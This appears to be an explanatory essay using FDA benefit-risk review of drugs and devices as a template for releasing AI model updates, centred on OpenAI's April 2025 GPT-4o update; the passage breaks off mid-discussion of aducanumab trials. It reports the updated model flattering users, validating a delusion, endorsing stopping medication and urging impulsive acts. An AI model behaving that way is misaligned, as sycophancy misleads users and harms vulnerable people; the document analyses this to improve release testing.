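# Benefit-risk weighing in drug and device approval as a template for releasing AI model updates

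## How drugs, devices and AI model updates are released

Benefit-risk assessment is the judgment of whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks, given the uncertainty about both and the conditions of use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes this judgment before it lets a company sell a new medicine or a high-risk medical device, and it regularly approves products that it knows will injure some of the people who use them. Companies that run AI chatbots face a similar decision several times a year, when they consider releasing a model update. A model update is a new version of a deployed AI model, usually made by further training, that replaces the previous version for its users. The new version may write better code but also flatter people more or invent more facts. Both cases raise the question of when a company may release a product that is better in one respect and worse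 in another.

NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a US government report on holding AI systems to account, discusses public suggestions that AI rules borrow the FDA's risk classes, its review before sale and its database of harmful incidents. It describes these tools as worth considering, at least for high-risk systems, but notes that review before release could slow development. It covers AI systems in general, while an update is a narrower case because people are already using the product and the company could leave the old version in place.

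### The route of a drug

A new drug begins in the laboratory and in animals, where, according to the FDA's *The Drug Development Process*, researchers look for answers to basic questions about safety. Before anyone gives the drug to a human being, the company sends the FDA an application containing the animal data, details of manufacture and the plan for each study. Reviewers have 30 days to object. They can order a "clinical hold" if, for instance, volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, though holds are rare. Trials in people then run in three phases, for which the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives these typical figures:

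| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers learn | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How much the body tolerates; acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about safety; how to design phase 3 | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug helps a specific population; less common side effects | 25–30% |

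Multiplying the shares in the last column shows that only six or seven of every hundred drugs entering phase 1 get past phase 3. Trials expose more people to a drug as the evidence about it grows, so a drug that harms many of its users will usually fail while few people have taken it.

The company then files a New Drug Application, which must include every study, favourable or not, and a proposed label. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, a team of specialists has 6 to 10 months to decide on a complete application. Physicians and statisticians examine the clinical data, pharmacologists examine the animal data, and inspectors travel to trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld results. If questions remain, the agency may ask an advisory committee of outside experts, which includes a patient representative. A senior official makes the final decision. If the official decides to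 approve the drug, the agency and the company settle the wording of the label, which describes the basis for approval and how best to use the drug.

The statute requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations. A control group helps separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and the hopes of whoever is doing the measuring. For decades the usual interpretation was that the statute required two such trials, and the FDA's public guide still gives that number. BioPharma Dive, a trade publication, reported that FDA Commissioner Marty Makary and his deputy Vinay Prasad were ending what they called the "two-trial dogma", a standard from the 1960s that Congress had already loosened in 1997. The FDA's subsequent draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*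 (2026), sets out how one good trial plus confirmatory evidence can suffice. In *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), lawyers at the firm Latham & Watkins interpret the draft as making that combination the default.

The change partly makes official what reviewers were already doing. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued the studies behind every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, the most common number of studies per approval was one. He worries about the strength of the evidence. Drug approval is therefore moving towards less evidence before release, which matters to anyone using it as a template for AI model updates.

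### The routes of a device

The FDA scrutinizes riskier devices more closely. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes three classes. Class I covers products with minimal potential for harm, such as elastic bandages. Manufacturers don't have to notify the agency before selling about 74% of the device types in this class, according to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. Class II devices carry moderate risk. Most of their manufacturers file a 510(k) notification, which must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a legally marketed device with which the FDA compares it. X-ray machines, dialysis machines and fetal monitors have come to market this way.

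Class III contains devices that support life, that surgeons implant, or that could present an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. These need premarket approval, the strictest route. According to the device version of the FDA's *Step 3*, which lists implanted defibrillators as an example, approval requires scientific evidence that the possible health benefits outweigh the possible risks and that the device will significantly help a large portion of the target population. A manufacturer cannot rely on another device's results. The De Novo route is for new types of device that have no predicate but whose risks ordinary controls can manage.

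A model update always replaces an earlier version, which is something like a device's predicate. The update's risk class is much less obvious, because the same chatbot drafts birthday messages and answers questions about medication.

### What "safe" means in law

The FDA approves drugs, and devices that go through premarket approval, without finding them harmless. Because all drugs can have adverse effects, the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) treats a drug as safe if its benefits are shown to outweigh its risks. The FDA's 2026 draft keeps this interpretation, ties it to the conditions of use in the label, and adds that a drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit. A drug must be shown to be effective before the FDA weighs its benefits against its risks.

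For devices, the U.S. Code's *§ 360c* (2010) also requires officials to judge safety and effectiveness by weighing probable benefit against probable risk, for the intended users and under the labelled conditions. The implementing regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 860.7* (2012), sets two tests for safety. The probable health benefits must outweigh the probable risks when the device comes with adequate directions and warnings, and the evidence must show the absence of "unreasonable risk of illness or injury".

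The Supreme Court applied this idea to terminally ill patients in *United States v. Rutherford*. Terminally ill cancer patients had sued for access to Laetrile, a substance related to a compound in fruit kernels, which the FDA had not approved. An appeals court sided with them, holding that "safe" and "effective" had no reasonable application to patients who would die of cancer regardless of treatment. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Thurgood Marshall (1979) wrote that few if any drugs are completely safe, and that a drug is unsafe for anyone, including the terminally ill, if its possible therapeutic benefit does not offset its potential to kill or injure. He added that even a drug with no effect can be dangerous, because a patient may take it in place of a treatment that works.

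Marshall's second point applies fairly well to chatbots. A reply that warmly endorses a bad plan can do harm even if it contains no dangerous instructions, because it replaces the objection the user needed to hear.

The legal definition of "safe" is harder to apply to AI models where it depends on the label. A drug is judged safe for a particular use, so the same molecule can be safe for one group of patients and unsafe for another. If a drug's benefits outweigh its risks only in an identifiable group, the FDA can approve it for that group alone. The agency can also refuse a drug that some patients would knowingly accept, because it judges for the intended population as a whole. A general-purpose chatbot has no such label, and an update to its default model reaches programmers and people in a mental health crisis on the same day.

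### How a company makes and checks an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the GPT-4o episode, describes the process as of spring 2025 and is one of the more detailed public accounts of it. OpenAI had added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff typically tested many small training changes separately, combined them into a single model and then evaluated the result.

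This training, called post-training, starts from a base model, a network that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers first train the base model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers' system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores come from several reward signals, which reflect whether a response is correct, helpful or safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave), or whether users like it. The choice and weighting of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

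A candidate model then went through four kinds of check. *Offline evaluations* tested it on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In *spot checks*, which OpenAI staff informally called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked with the model at length and judged whether it felt right. *Safety evaluations* focused on harm by malicious users and on answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide. For the most advanced models, the company added tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with bioweapons, and adversarial testing by people inside and outside the company. Finally, a small *A/B test* gave randomly chosen users the new version and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and patterns of use.

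Only some of these checks, including the safety evaluations, were launch-blocking, meaning they could stop a release. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress over time than to hold back a launch.

A drug reviewer would recognise the A/B test as a randomised comparison with a concurrent control, the strongest clinical trial design, and OpenAI could run one quickly on live users. But the test recorded whether people liked the responses and kept using the product. A drug trial that measured only whether patients liked the drug would give the FDA very little evidence of its benefits and risks.

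### Capability, honesty and sycophancy

An update can improve some of a model's qualities and worsen others because they can change independently. *Capability* is how well a model performs tasks, which developers measure using test questions with known answers. *Honesty* is how well a model's assertions, and the certainty it expresses, match the information available to it. Developers estimate it from rates of hallucination and deception. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

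Under the Model Spec, the facts in a reply to an objective question should not change with the way the user phrases it. This passage, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), an account of the GPT-4o affair by four former US government technologists, leads almost directly to a test for sycophancy. A tester can ask questions neutrally, ask them again with the user's own mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer shifts toward that opinion. A model that solves a problem correctly the first time but endorses the user's wrong solution the second time is no less capable than before. Another model might never shift its answers this way but still make up references, which is dishonest but not sycophantic. Public test sets for sycophancy already existed when GPT-4o went wrong, including one from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

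A model can become more capable and less sycophantic at the same time. Georgetown Law cites research suggesting that sycophancy increases with model size, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the safety document for a later and more capable family of models, reports better benchmark results along with less hallucination and less sycophancy. If an update improves one but worsens the other, that is therefore at least partly a result of how its developers trained it.

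A *behavioural regression* occurs when a model behaves worse than its previous version in some respect, such as honesty or sycophancy. A model can regress in honesty and still be more honest than most of its competitors. To find a regression, a developer has to run the same tests on both versions. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card*, for example, reports such a comparison between the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model and the October 3 version that replaced it.

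### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The update combined several candidate improvements, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

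A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal was a reasonable thing to add. But users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how that can happen without anyone intending it. Say the primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the user-feedback signal scores the frank answer at 0.4 and the flattering one at 0.9. If *w* is the share of the total reward that comes from user feedback, the totals are:

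- frank answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering answer: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The two are equal at *w* = 0.375. Below that point, training pushes the model towards frankness, and above it, towards flattery, even though neither signal has changed. Several small changes that shift the balance could together cross such a point even if none would alone.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the update. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for it and had not asked its expert testers to look for it. Some testers worried more about the model's tone and style, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

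The company's numbers were favourable, but a few experienced testers were uneasy about something the measurements were not designed to detect. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

By OpenAI's own description, the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law collected examples that users had posted, in which the model praised a plainly absurd business idea, supported a decision to stop taking medication, and told someone who reported hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." These examples establish that the behaviour occurred but not how often, and OpenAI published no rate. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a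 suck-up* that chief executive Sam Altman had conceded that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognised the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the effect. On Monday, April 28, it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old model back first and paying users later on April 29, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited in the same article, explained that new instructions alone would not be enough because once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights, the numerical values that training sets, and nobody can simply switch it off. In its first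 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had ended up with responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Nearly all of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. Georgetown Law notes that the company has not disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide on releases, and that it is still unclear who approved the update and how it scored against earlier models. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also blamed the system message that the update launched with. This is consistent with the account of the reward signals, but it makes their contribution harder to judge. The older model may have had the same fault. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that by March 2025 Altman was receiving emails about conversations in which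 users felt understood as never before, at a time when the chatbot was already validating delusions. The rollback undid a regression, but it restored a version that nobody outside the company had shown to be acceptable.

On May 2, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy during the deployment process, give spot checks more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, in some cases run an early "alpha" phase with volunteers, and describe known limitations even for small updates. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, which amounts to admitting that it had not updated its tests to reflect this change in use. Its central commitment was to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good.

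OpenAI's commitment contains two different rules. A blocking concern stops a launch no matter how much more capable the model is. But OpenAI also promised to approve each model's behaviour by "weighing both quantitative and qualitative signals", which allows a gain on one measure to make up for a loss on another. Every update will probably be slightly worse than its predecessor on some measure of behaviour, so blocking every update that got worse on any measure would stop nearly all of them. OpenAI did not say how large a regression would block a launch, or whether a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it.

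## The FDA's table of benefits, risks and uncertainties

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks without a formula. Its reviewers record the considerations in a table called the Benefit-Risk Framework, which separates the evidence on each point from the conclusion they draw from it. According to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018), the official who decides whether to approve the drug completes the final version, and the agency has published these tables with its reviews of approved drugs since late 2015.

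### Why the table has no total

The FDA began developing the table in 2009, partly because people outside the agency wanted clearer reasons for its decisions. According to the FDA's *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013), staff went back to difficult past cases and interviewed the specialists who had worked on them. They found that reviewers had considered a drug's effects alongside the severity of the disease and the quality of other treatments, though perhaps not explicitly. The table's rows come from those interviews.

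In 2012 Congress made this work a legal duty by requiring the FDA to adopt a "structured risk-benefit assessment framework". The framework was meant to help reviewers consider benefits and risks in a balanced way, make their discussions and decisions more consistent, and communicate the results. The law specified that the criteria for approving a drug would stay the same. The public would, however, have a better chance of understanding why a drug didn't meet them.

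Congress did not specify whether the assessment should be numerical. Some people had urged the FDA to give each benefit and risk a weight and add them up. The FDA declined, arguing that choosing the weights takes many judgments that are "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary", and that a complex model would hide those judgments from outsiders. It also thought such models were best suited to yes-or-no decisions, whereas it often approves a drug with conditions. In its 2023 guidance, the FDA still describes the final judgment as qualitative and subjective, and says more formal analyses may inform it but not determine it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, says one of its working groups likewise recommended a structured and "mainly qualitative" approach.

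The FDA wants the table's entries to be as quantitative as possible, but the table doesn't combine them into a total score. It doesn't specify how much benefit makes up for how much harm, so two officials could agree on every entry and still reach opposite decisions. The FDA accepts that this happens among its own experts. When members of a review team disagree, they are supposed to note the disagreement in the summary and explain how they resolved it.

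### What reviewers write in each row

The table has two columns. Under "Evidence and Uncertainties", reviewers enter the facts, the gaps in them and any assumptions they made to fill those gaps. Under "Conclusions and Reasons", they explain what they think the evidence means for the decision.

The *analysis of condition* describes the illness, who has it, how it progresses and which of its effects matter most to patients. *Current treatment options* covers approved drugs, off-label uses of other drugs, and non-drug treatments, along with their shortcomings. These two rows concern the disease rather than the product, so reviewers can draw on them again when they review another drug for it.

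Reviewers use the *benefit* row to judge how good the trials were, whether they measured something patients care about, how large the effect was and how long it lasted. They also look at how the effect varied between patients, since a modest average can hide large gains for a few. The *risk and risk management* row, which the FDA merged from two rows in 2017, covers how severe, frequent and reversible each harm is, and whether doctors can predict, detect or prevent it. Reviewers also consider whether the trials were large and long enough to reveal the harms, and whether patients will be monitored less well in ordinary practice than in the trials.

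The *conclusions* bring all of this together. The FDA suggests considering some easily overlooked points here, such as whether the harms come early and the benefits only years later, and whether the patients in most danger also gain the most.

Lecanemab, an antibody that Eisai sells as Leqembi for Alzheimer's disease, shows how the rows work together. The entries below paraphrase, condense and rearrange the written assessment in the FDA's *Approval Package* (2023). Percentages compare lecanemab with placebo.

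| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Progressive loss of memory, language and thinking; survival of generally 4 to 8 years after a dementia diagnosis; 6.7 million Americans aged 65 or over have Alzheimer's dementia | A serious disease that eventually takes away the ability to manage daily life |
| Current treatment options | Older drugs bring modest benefits; unclear whether they slow the loss of brain cells | Urgent need for drugs that slow or stop the disease |
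| Benefit | After 18 months, decline on a dementia rating scale was 0.45 points (27%) smaller than on placebo; no benefit on this scale in patients with two copies of the gene variant ApoE ε4 | A clinically meaningful slowing of decline; size of the benefit uncertain in patients with two copies |
| Risk and risk management | Swelling or small bleeds on brain scans, 21% against 9%; the same with symptoms, 3% against 0.2%; larger brain haemorrhages, 0.7% against 0.1%; three deaths in which the drug may have played a part | Usually without symptoms; manageable with a prominent warning, genetic testing before treatment, monitoring and further studies |
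| Conclusions | | The evidence supports approval, and no safety problem rules it out |

The 0.45-point difference is evidence, while calling it "clinically meaningful" is a judgment. A critic who thinks patients would never notice such a small difference can accept everything in the evidence column and dispute only that judgment in the column beside it.

The table also shows the hardest part of the decision, which was whether to include patients with two copies of ApoE ε4 in the indication. They made up 16% of those who received the drug in the trial. Scans showed brain swelling or bleeding in 45% of them, against 22% of similar patients on placebo, and their benefit was the least certain. The FDA included them, used the label to advise doctors to test for the gene, and required Eisai to study these patients in a trial due to finish in 2029 and to follow users of the drug in a registry until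 2035. Another regulator might reasonably have excluded them on the same evidence.

### When the FDA accepts a serious risk

In its 2023 guidance the FDA gives six examples of circumstances that can support approving a drug despite serious risks:

- The drug directly and meaningfully improves the most important outcomes of a serious or life-threatening disease.
- It has an important advantage over existing treatments, for instance because it works in patients whom they don't help.
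- Doctors, patients or the company can take adequate measures to reduce the risk after approval.
- The benefits outweigh the risks in an identifiable group, and the label limits the drug to that group.
- A lower dose preserves a meaningful benefit and has more acceptable risks.
- Patients and doctors can tell early on whether the drug is working, so anyone it doesn't help can stop taking it.

The manufacturer of the multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri withdrew it in 2005, a year after approval, because of a link to a rare and often fatal brain disease. At a public meeting in 2006, patients said they would take it knowing the danger. The FDA let it return with restricted distribution, partly because it worked better than other treatments.

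The FDA is likely to tolerate less risk when many safer treatments are available, or when a preventive medicine goes to people who may be healthy. For example, a hypothetical drug might halve the risk of dying from a disease but itself kill 2 of every 1,000 people who take it. It would prevent 200 deaths and cause 2 among 1,000 patients with a 40% risk of dying from the disease, but prevent 1 death and cause 2 among 1,000 healthy people with a 0.2% risk. Similarly, if an older, harmless drug already prevented 199 of the 200 deaths among the patients, switching them all to the new drug would prevent one more death and cause two.

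The FDA treats uncertainty in the same way. It may approve a drug for a serious disease that has no good treatments even when much remains unknown about the drug's benefits or risks. It is unlikely to accept as much uncertainty about a drug for a minor complaint that other drugs already relieve.

### The size, odds and duration of each effect

For devices, the FDA breaks benefits and harms down further. Its *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) has reviewers describe each benefit by its type, its size, the probability that a patient will experience it and how long it lasts. They describe harms by severity, probability and duration, and also consider the harms together, because several minor ones can add up to a substantial one. They consider a benefit's size and probability together too, since a large benefit may justify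 a device's risks even if few patients experience it, but a small benefit may have to reach many patients to do so.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an implant for people with a severe chronic condition who have not been helped by any other treatment. About 75% of patients benefit substantially, but the trial followed them for only a year, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The surgery kills 1% of patients. The probability of other harmful events after implantation is below 3%, and so is the probability of a later fracture, mechanical failure or bad biological reaction. The FDA says it would probably approve this device because the patients have few or no alternatives, most of them accept these odds, and limiting the operation to specially trained surgeons would reduce the risk.

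AI developers could use this breakdown with little change. "More sycophantic" might mean that a model compliments every question, a frequent but trivial harm, or that it occasionally supports someone's decision to stop taking medication, which is rare but grave. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users acted on such a reply, 5,000 people a week would be affected. Duration also matters, because a user who quits a job or a treatment with the new model's encouragement may live with the result for years, even though the developer can restore the old model within a day.

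FDA reviewers generally leave out purely theoretical benefits and risks and rely on those supported by valid scientific evidence. Isolated case reports and unsubstantiated opinions can't establish that a device is safe or effective, but the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable.

### The European effects table

The EMA summarises a drug's effects in a more compact format called an effects table. A hypothetical example in its *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014), based on the cancer drug vandetanib, lists favourable effects first, then unfavourable ones. Each effect has one row, with columns for a short description, the unit of measurement, the result on placebo, the result on the drug, the strength of the evidence and references.

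*Benefit/Risk assessment* (Kouroumalis, 2019), a set of teaching slides, fills in the table for lenvatinib, another cancer drug. The median time until the disease progressed or the patient died was 18.3 months on lenvatinib and 3.6 on placebo. The next line covers survival, for which the trial had not yet produced a median in either group. The estimated risk of death was 20% lower on lenvatinib, but the uncertainty ranged from 43% lower to 12% higher, and patients had switched from one group's treatment to the other's (crossover), which weakened the comparison. From these two lines, a reader can see that the drug delays the disease but that nobody has yet shown it prolongs life.

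The EMA's effects table has no column for conclusions and no row for the disease. Assessors cover those in the surrounding text, and in the lecanemab report the table comes just before the discussion of how much each effect matters. The EMA's table is therefore better than the FDA's for comparing numbers but worse for following an argument.

Both can mislead if the entries overlap. Kouroumalis lists double counting among the common faults of effects tables. In one example, the first line reports patients whose disease score stayed below 2.6 (28.9% on the drug, 15.0% on placebo), and the next reports those whose score stayed at or below 3.2 (43.8% and 28.6%). Every patient counted on the first line is also counted on the second, so one benefit looks like two. An AI company would make the same mistake if it listed thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and time spent with the model as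 three separate benefits, because all three largely reflect whether people like the model.

### The FDA's table for the GPT-4o update

OpenAI did not fill in a table like this before it released the GPT-4o update, as far as its published accounts show. The table below contains only what the company could have entered the day before the release, based on its own later statements and the New York Times reporting on the emails to Altman.

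| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | *Empty.* OpenAI wanted to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, but had no defined group of users with a defined problem | *Empty* |
| Current options | The existing version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI could leave in place; emails since March or earlier about conversations in which users felt understood as never before | *Empty.* No published judgment on whether the existing version was already too sycophantic |
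| Benefit | Offline evaluations generally good; users in a small A/B test seemed to like the update; no measurement of whether its replies served them better | Users' reactions favour a release |
| Risk and risk management | Sycophancy: staff had discussed the risk, but *no measurement*; some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | The testers' unease is not enough to delay the release; *no precaution* against sycophancy that OpenAI has described |
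| Conclusions | | Release, because of the positive signals from users |

The lack of data on sycophancy is the most damaging gap, and it would have been the easiest to fill. OpenAI already had the model, the previous version to compare it with, and public sycophancy test sets, whereas a drug company that lacks data on a side effect may need a new trial lasting years.

Writing "not measured" next to "sycophancy" in the table would have given OpenAI's staff no new information, though it would have put the gap on the same page as the favourable A/B results. The FDA's rule about how much uncertainty to tolerate would probably have affected the decision more. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, most of the people affected did not urgently need it, and the alternative was to keep a version they were already using. Under those conditions, the FDA accepts little uncertainty about serious harm.

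A developer can imagine hundreds of faults that a new model might have, and it would never release anything if each one counted against the update until someone disproved it. The distinction the FDA draws for devices helps here. Before launch, sycophancy was only a suspicion, which was enough to justify running a test but not rejecting an update.

### A product without an indication

Running the missing test would have filled the gap in the risk row. The gap in the first row is harder to fill because a general-purpose model has no indication, meaning no defined group of patients and usually no illness to relieve.

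*Safe before sale* (2023), a study of FDA-style oversight for AI by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, notes that the comparison is limited because medical devices are not general purpose. The FDA therefore mostly assesses safety and effectiveness in narrow contexts. The institute is concerned that reviewers working this way may miss risks that spread across society and abilities that nobody expected.

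The table is also hard to use for weighing a gain in capability against a loss of honesty, because the rows on the disease and its treatments largely determine how much harm the FDA will accept. The FDA approved lecanemab, which sometimes causes brain haemorrhages, because Alzheimer's disease destroys people's minds and the older drugs do little to stop it. If lecanemab only made healthy people slightly sharper, the same risks would disqualify it. A chatbot update does not treat a comparable disease. A developer could fill in those rows by treating its users as healthy people with a safe alternative, but then it should accept almost no serious harm, and few updates that worsen honesty at all would pass. If it leaves the rows blank, it can no longer use the table to decide how strict to be.

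The benefits and harms of an update may also fall on different people. A patient who takes lecanemab risks a haemorrhage to protect their own memory. If an update makes a model better at writing code but also more flattering, programmers may get most of the benefit while people in distress suffer most of the harm, and an average over all users would hide this. The FDA has some experience with this problem from reviewing opioid painkillers, where it considers misuse and overdose among people other than the patient. But it can still start by asking how much the drug helps patients in pain.

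One reply is to replace indications with defined uses, such as coding, schoolwork or personal advice, and fill in a table for each. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends a similar approach, in which existing sector regulators review AI models for sets of uses, according to the level of risk. As a hypothetical example, an update completes 70% of coding tasks, up from 60%, and endorses users' mistaken opinions in 12% of test conversations, up from 8%. For simplicity, this sycophancy rate is the same across uses.

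| | Coding | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Software that is faulty or slow to write | Decisions about health, money or relationships |
| Current options | The previous version, other coding tools, colleagues | The previous version, friends, professionals |
| Benefit | 70% of tasks completed, up from 60% | None measured |
| Risk and risk management | 12% mistaken endorsements, up from 8%; running the code exposes many of the errors | 12%, up from 8%; users may act on the reply before anything exposes the error |
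| Conclusion | Release | Keep the previous version |

The same regression is acceptable in only one of the two uses, for reasons similar to those the FDA applies to drugs. Programmers have a concrete need and can often tell quickly whether the model has met it, much like patients who can stop taking a drug that isn't working. Someone who asks whether to leave a marriage may mistake flattery for insight and return for more of it.

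This reply answers much of the objection, but it works only if the developer can separate the uses. That is fairly easy when a company sells a separate coding product, because it can update the model only there. With a general chatbot, a person may start by fixing a spreadsheet and end up describing the debts recorded in it. The company could try to detect the change and hand the conversation to the older model, but it would sometimes do so too late or not at all. Doctors also prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has not approved, but they are trained to judge whether a drug suits the patient, and a chatbot's users have nobody to make that judgment for them.

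The institute wants regulators to approve the underlying model before release, not just its defined uses, and to require a second approval for particular applications in high-risk areas. A company that runs one default model for everyone would need something similar. If it can't separate coding from personal advice, it has to either base the decision on the strictest table or judge whether the benefit to programmers is worth the harm to people who came for advice.

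## Measured benefit and real benefit: surrogate endpoints and user ratings

A benefit-risk judgment is only as reliable as the evidence that the benefit is real. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI relied largely on test scores and users' reactions. Drug trials, too, often measure something other than the benefit patients hope for, so regulators ask for separate proof that the measurement predicts the benefit.

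### Direct and surrogate endpoints

An endpoint is what a trial measures to decide whether a drug works. A direct endpoint records how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for one of these outcomes. The legal definition, quoted in the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, includes laboratory measurements, radiographic images and physical signs. Blood pressure is a common example. Patients lower their blood pressure to prevent outcomes such as strokes, but a trial that counts strokes needs more patients and more time than one that measures blood pressure.

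According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency based 45% of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012 on a surrogate endpoint. It grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A *candidate* surrogate is still under study. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little clinical data to validate it. A *validated* surrogate has a clear biological rationale and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. Blood pressure is validated for stroke because lowering it with a range of drugs reduced strokes in many trials.

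The range of drugs matters because a drug can affect patients in ways other than through the surrogate. If people with low blood pressure have fewer strokes, it doesn't follow that every drug that lowers blood pressure will help patients. A drug's total effect on survival is its effect through the surrogate plus its effect by every other route, and the surrogate captures only the first. A drug that prevented 10 deaths per 1,000 patients through the surrogate but caused 25 in other ways would increase deaths by 15 per 1,000, even though the surrogate measurements would look excellent.

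### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic warning about surrogate endpoints. Many heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These survivors are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the extra beats with drugs seemed sensible.

The trial began in June 1987 at 27 clinical centres, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of its registry entry. Doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to find out who responded. They then randomly assigned the responders to a drug (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already shown a benefit on the surrogate endpoint.

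In April 1989 the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators continued testing moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that too because of excess deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) advises against encainide and flecainide for heart attack survivors whose irregular beats cause few or no symptoms, even though both drugs may suppress the beats at first.

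A doctor treating these patients would have had trouble noticing that the drugs were causing deaths. Heartbeat recordings looked better, and when a patient died, the damage from the heart attack was an obvious explanation. Researchers found the harm only by comparing deaths with those in a placebo group.

### Accelerated approval and aducanumab

Waiting for direct evidence can also delay help for people who have a serious disease and no good treatment. In *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*, Cavazzoni describes how the agency addresses this through accelerated approval. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit to patients, if the drug may offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company still needs substantial evidence that the drug changes the surrogate. Because that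 change may not help patients, the company must also run a confirmatory trial after approval. If the trial fails, the FDA can take steps to remove the drug.

Aducanumab, an antibody from Biogen, clears clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Heidebrink and Paulson (2024) report in *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* that in an early trial with 165 participants, the highest dose had nearly cleared the amyloid after a year. Biogen then ran two identically designed trials, EMERGE with 1,638 participants and ENGAGE with 1,647, according to *Comparative Analysis of Aducanumab, Zagotenemab and Pioglitazone as Targeted Treatment Strategies*. Each compared a low dose, a high dose and a placebo over 18 months.

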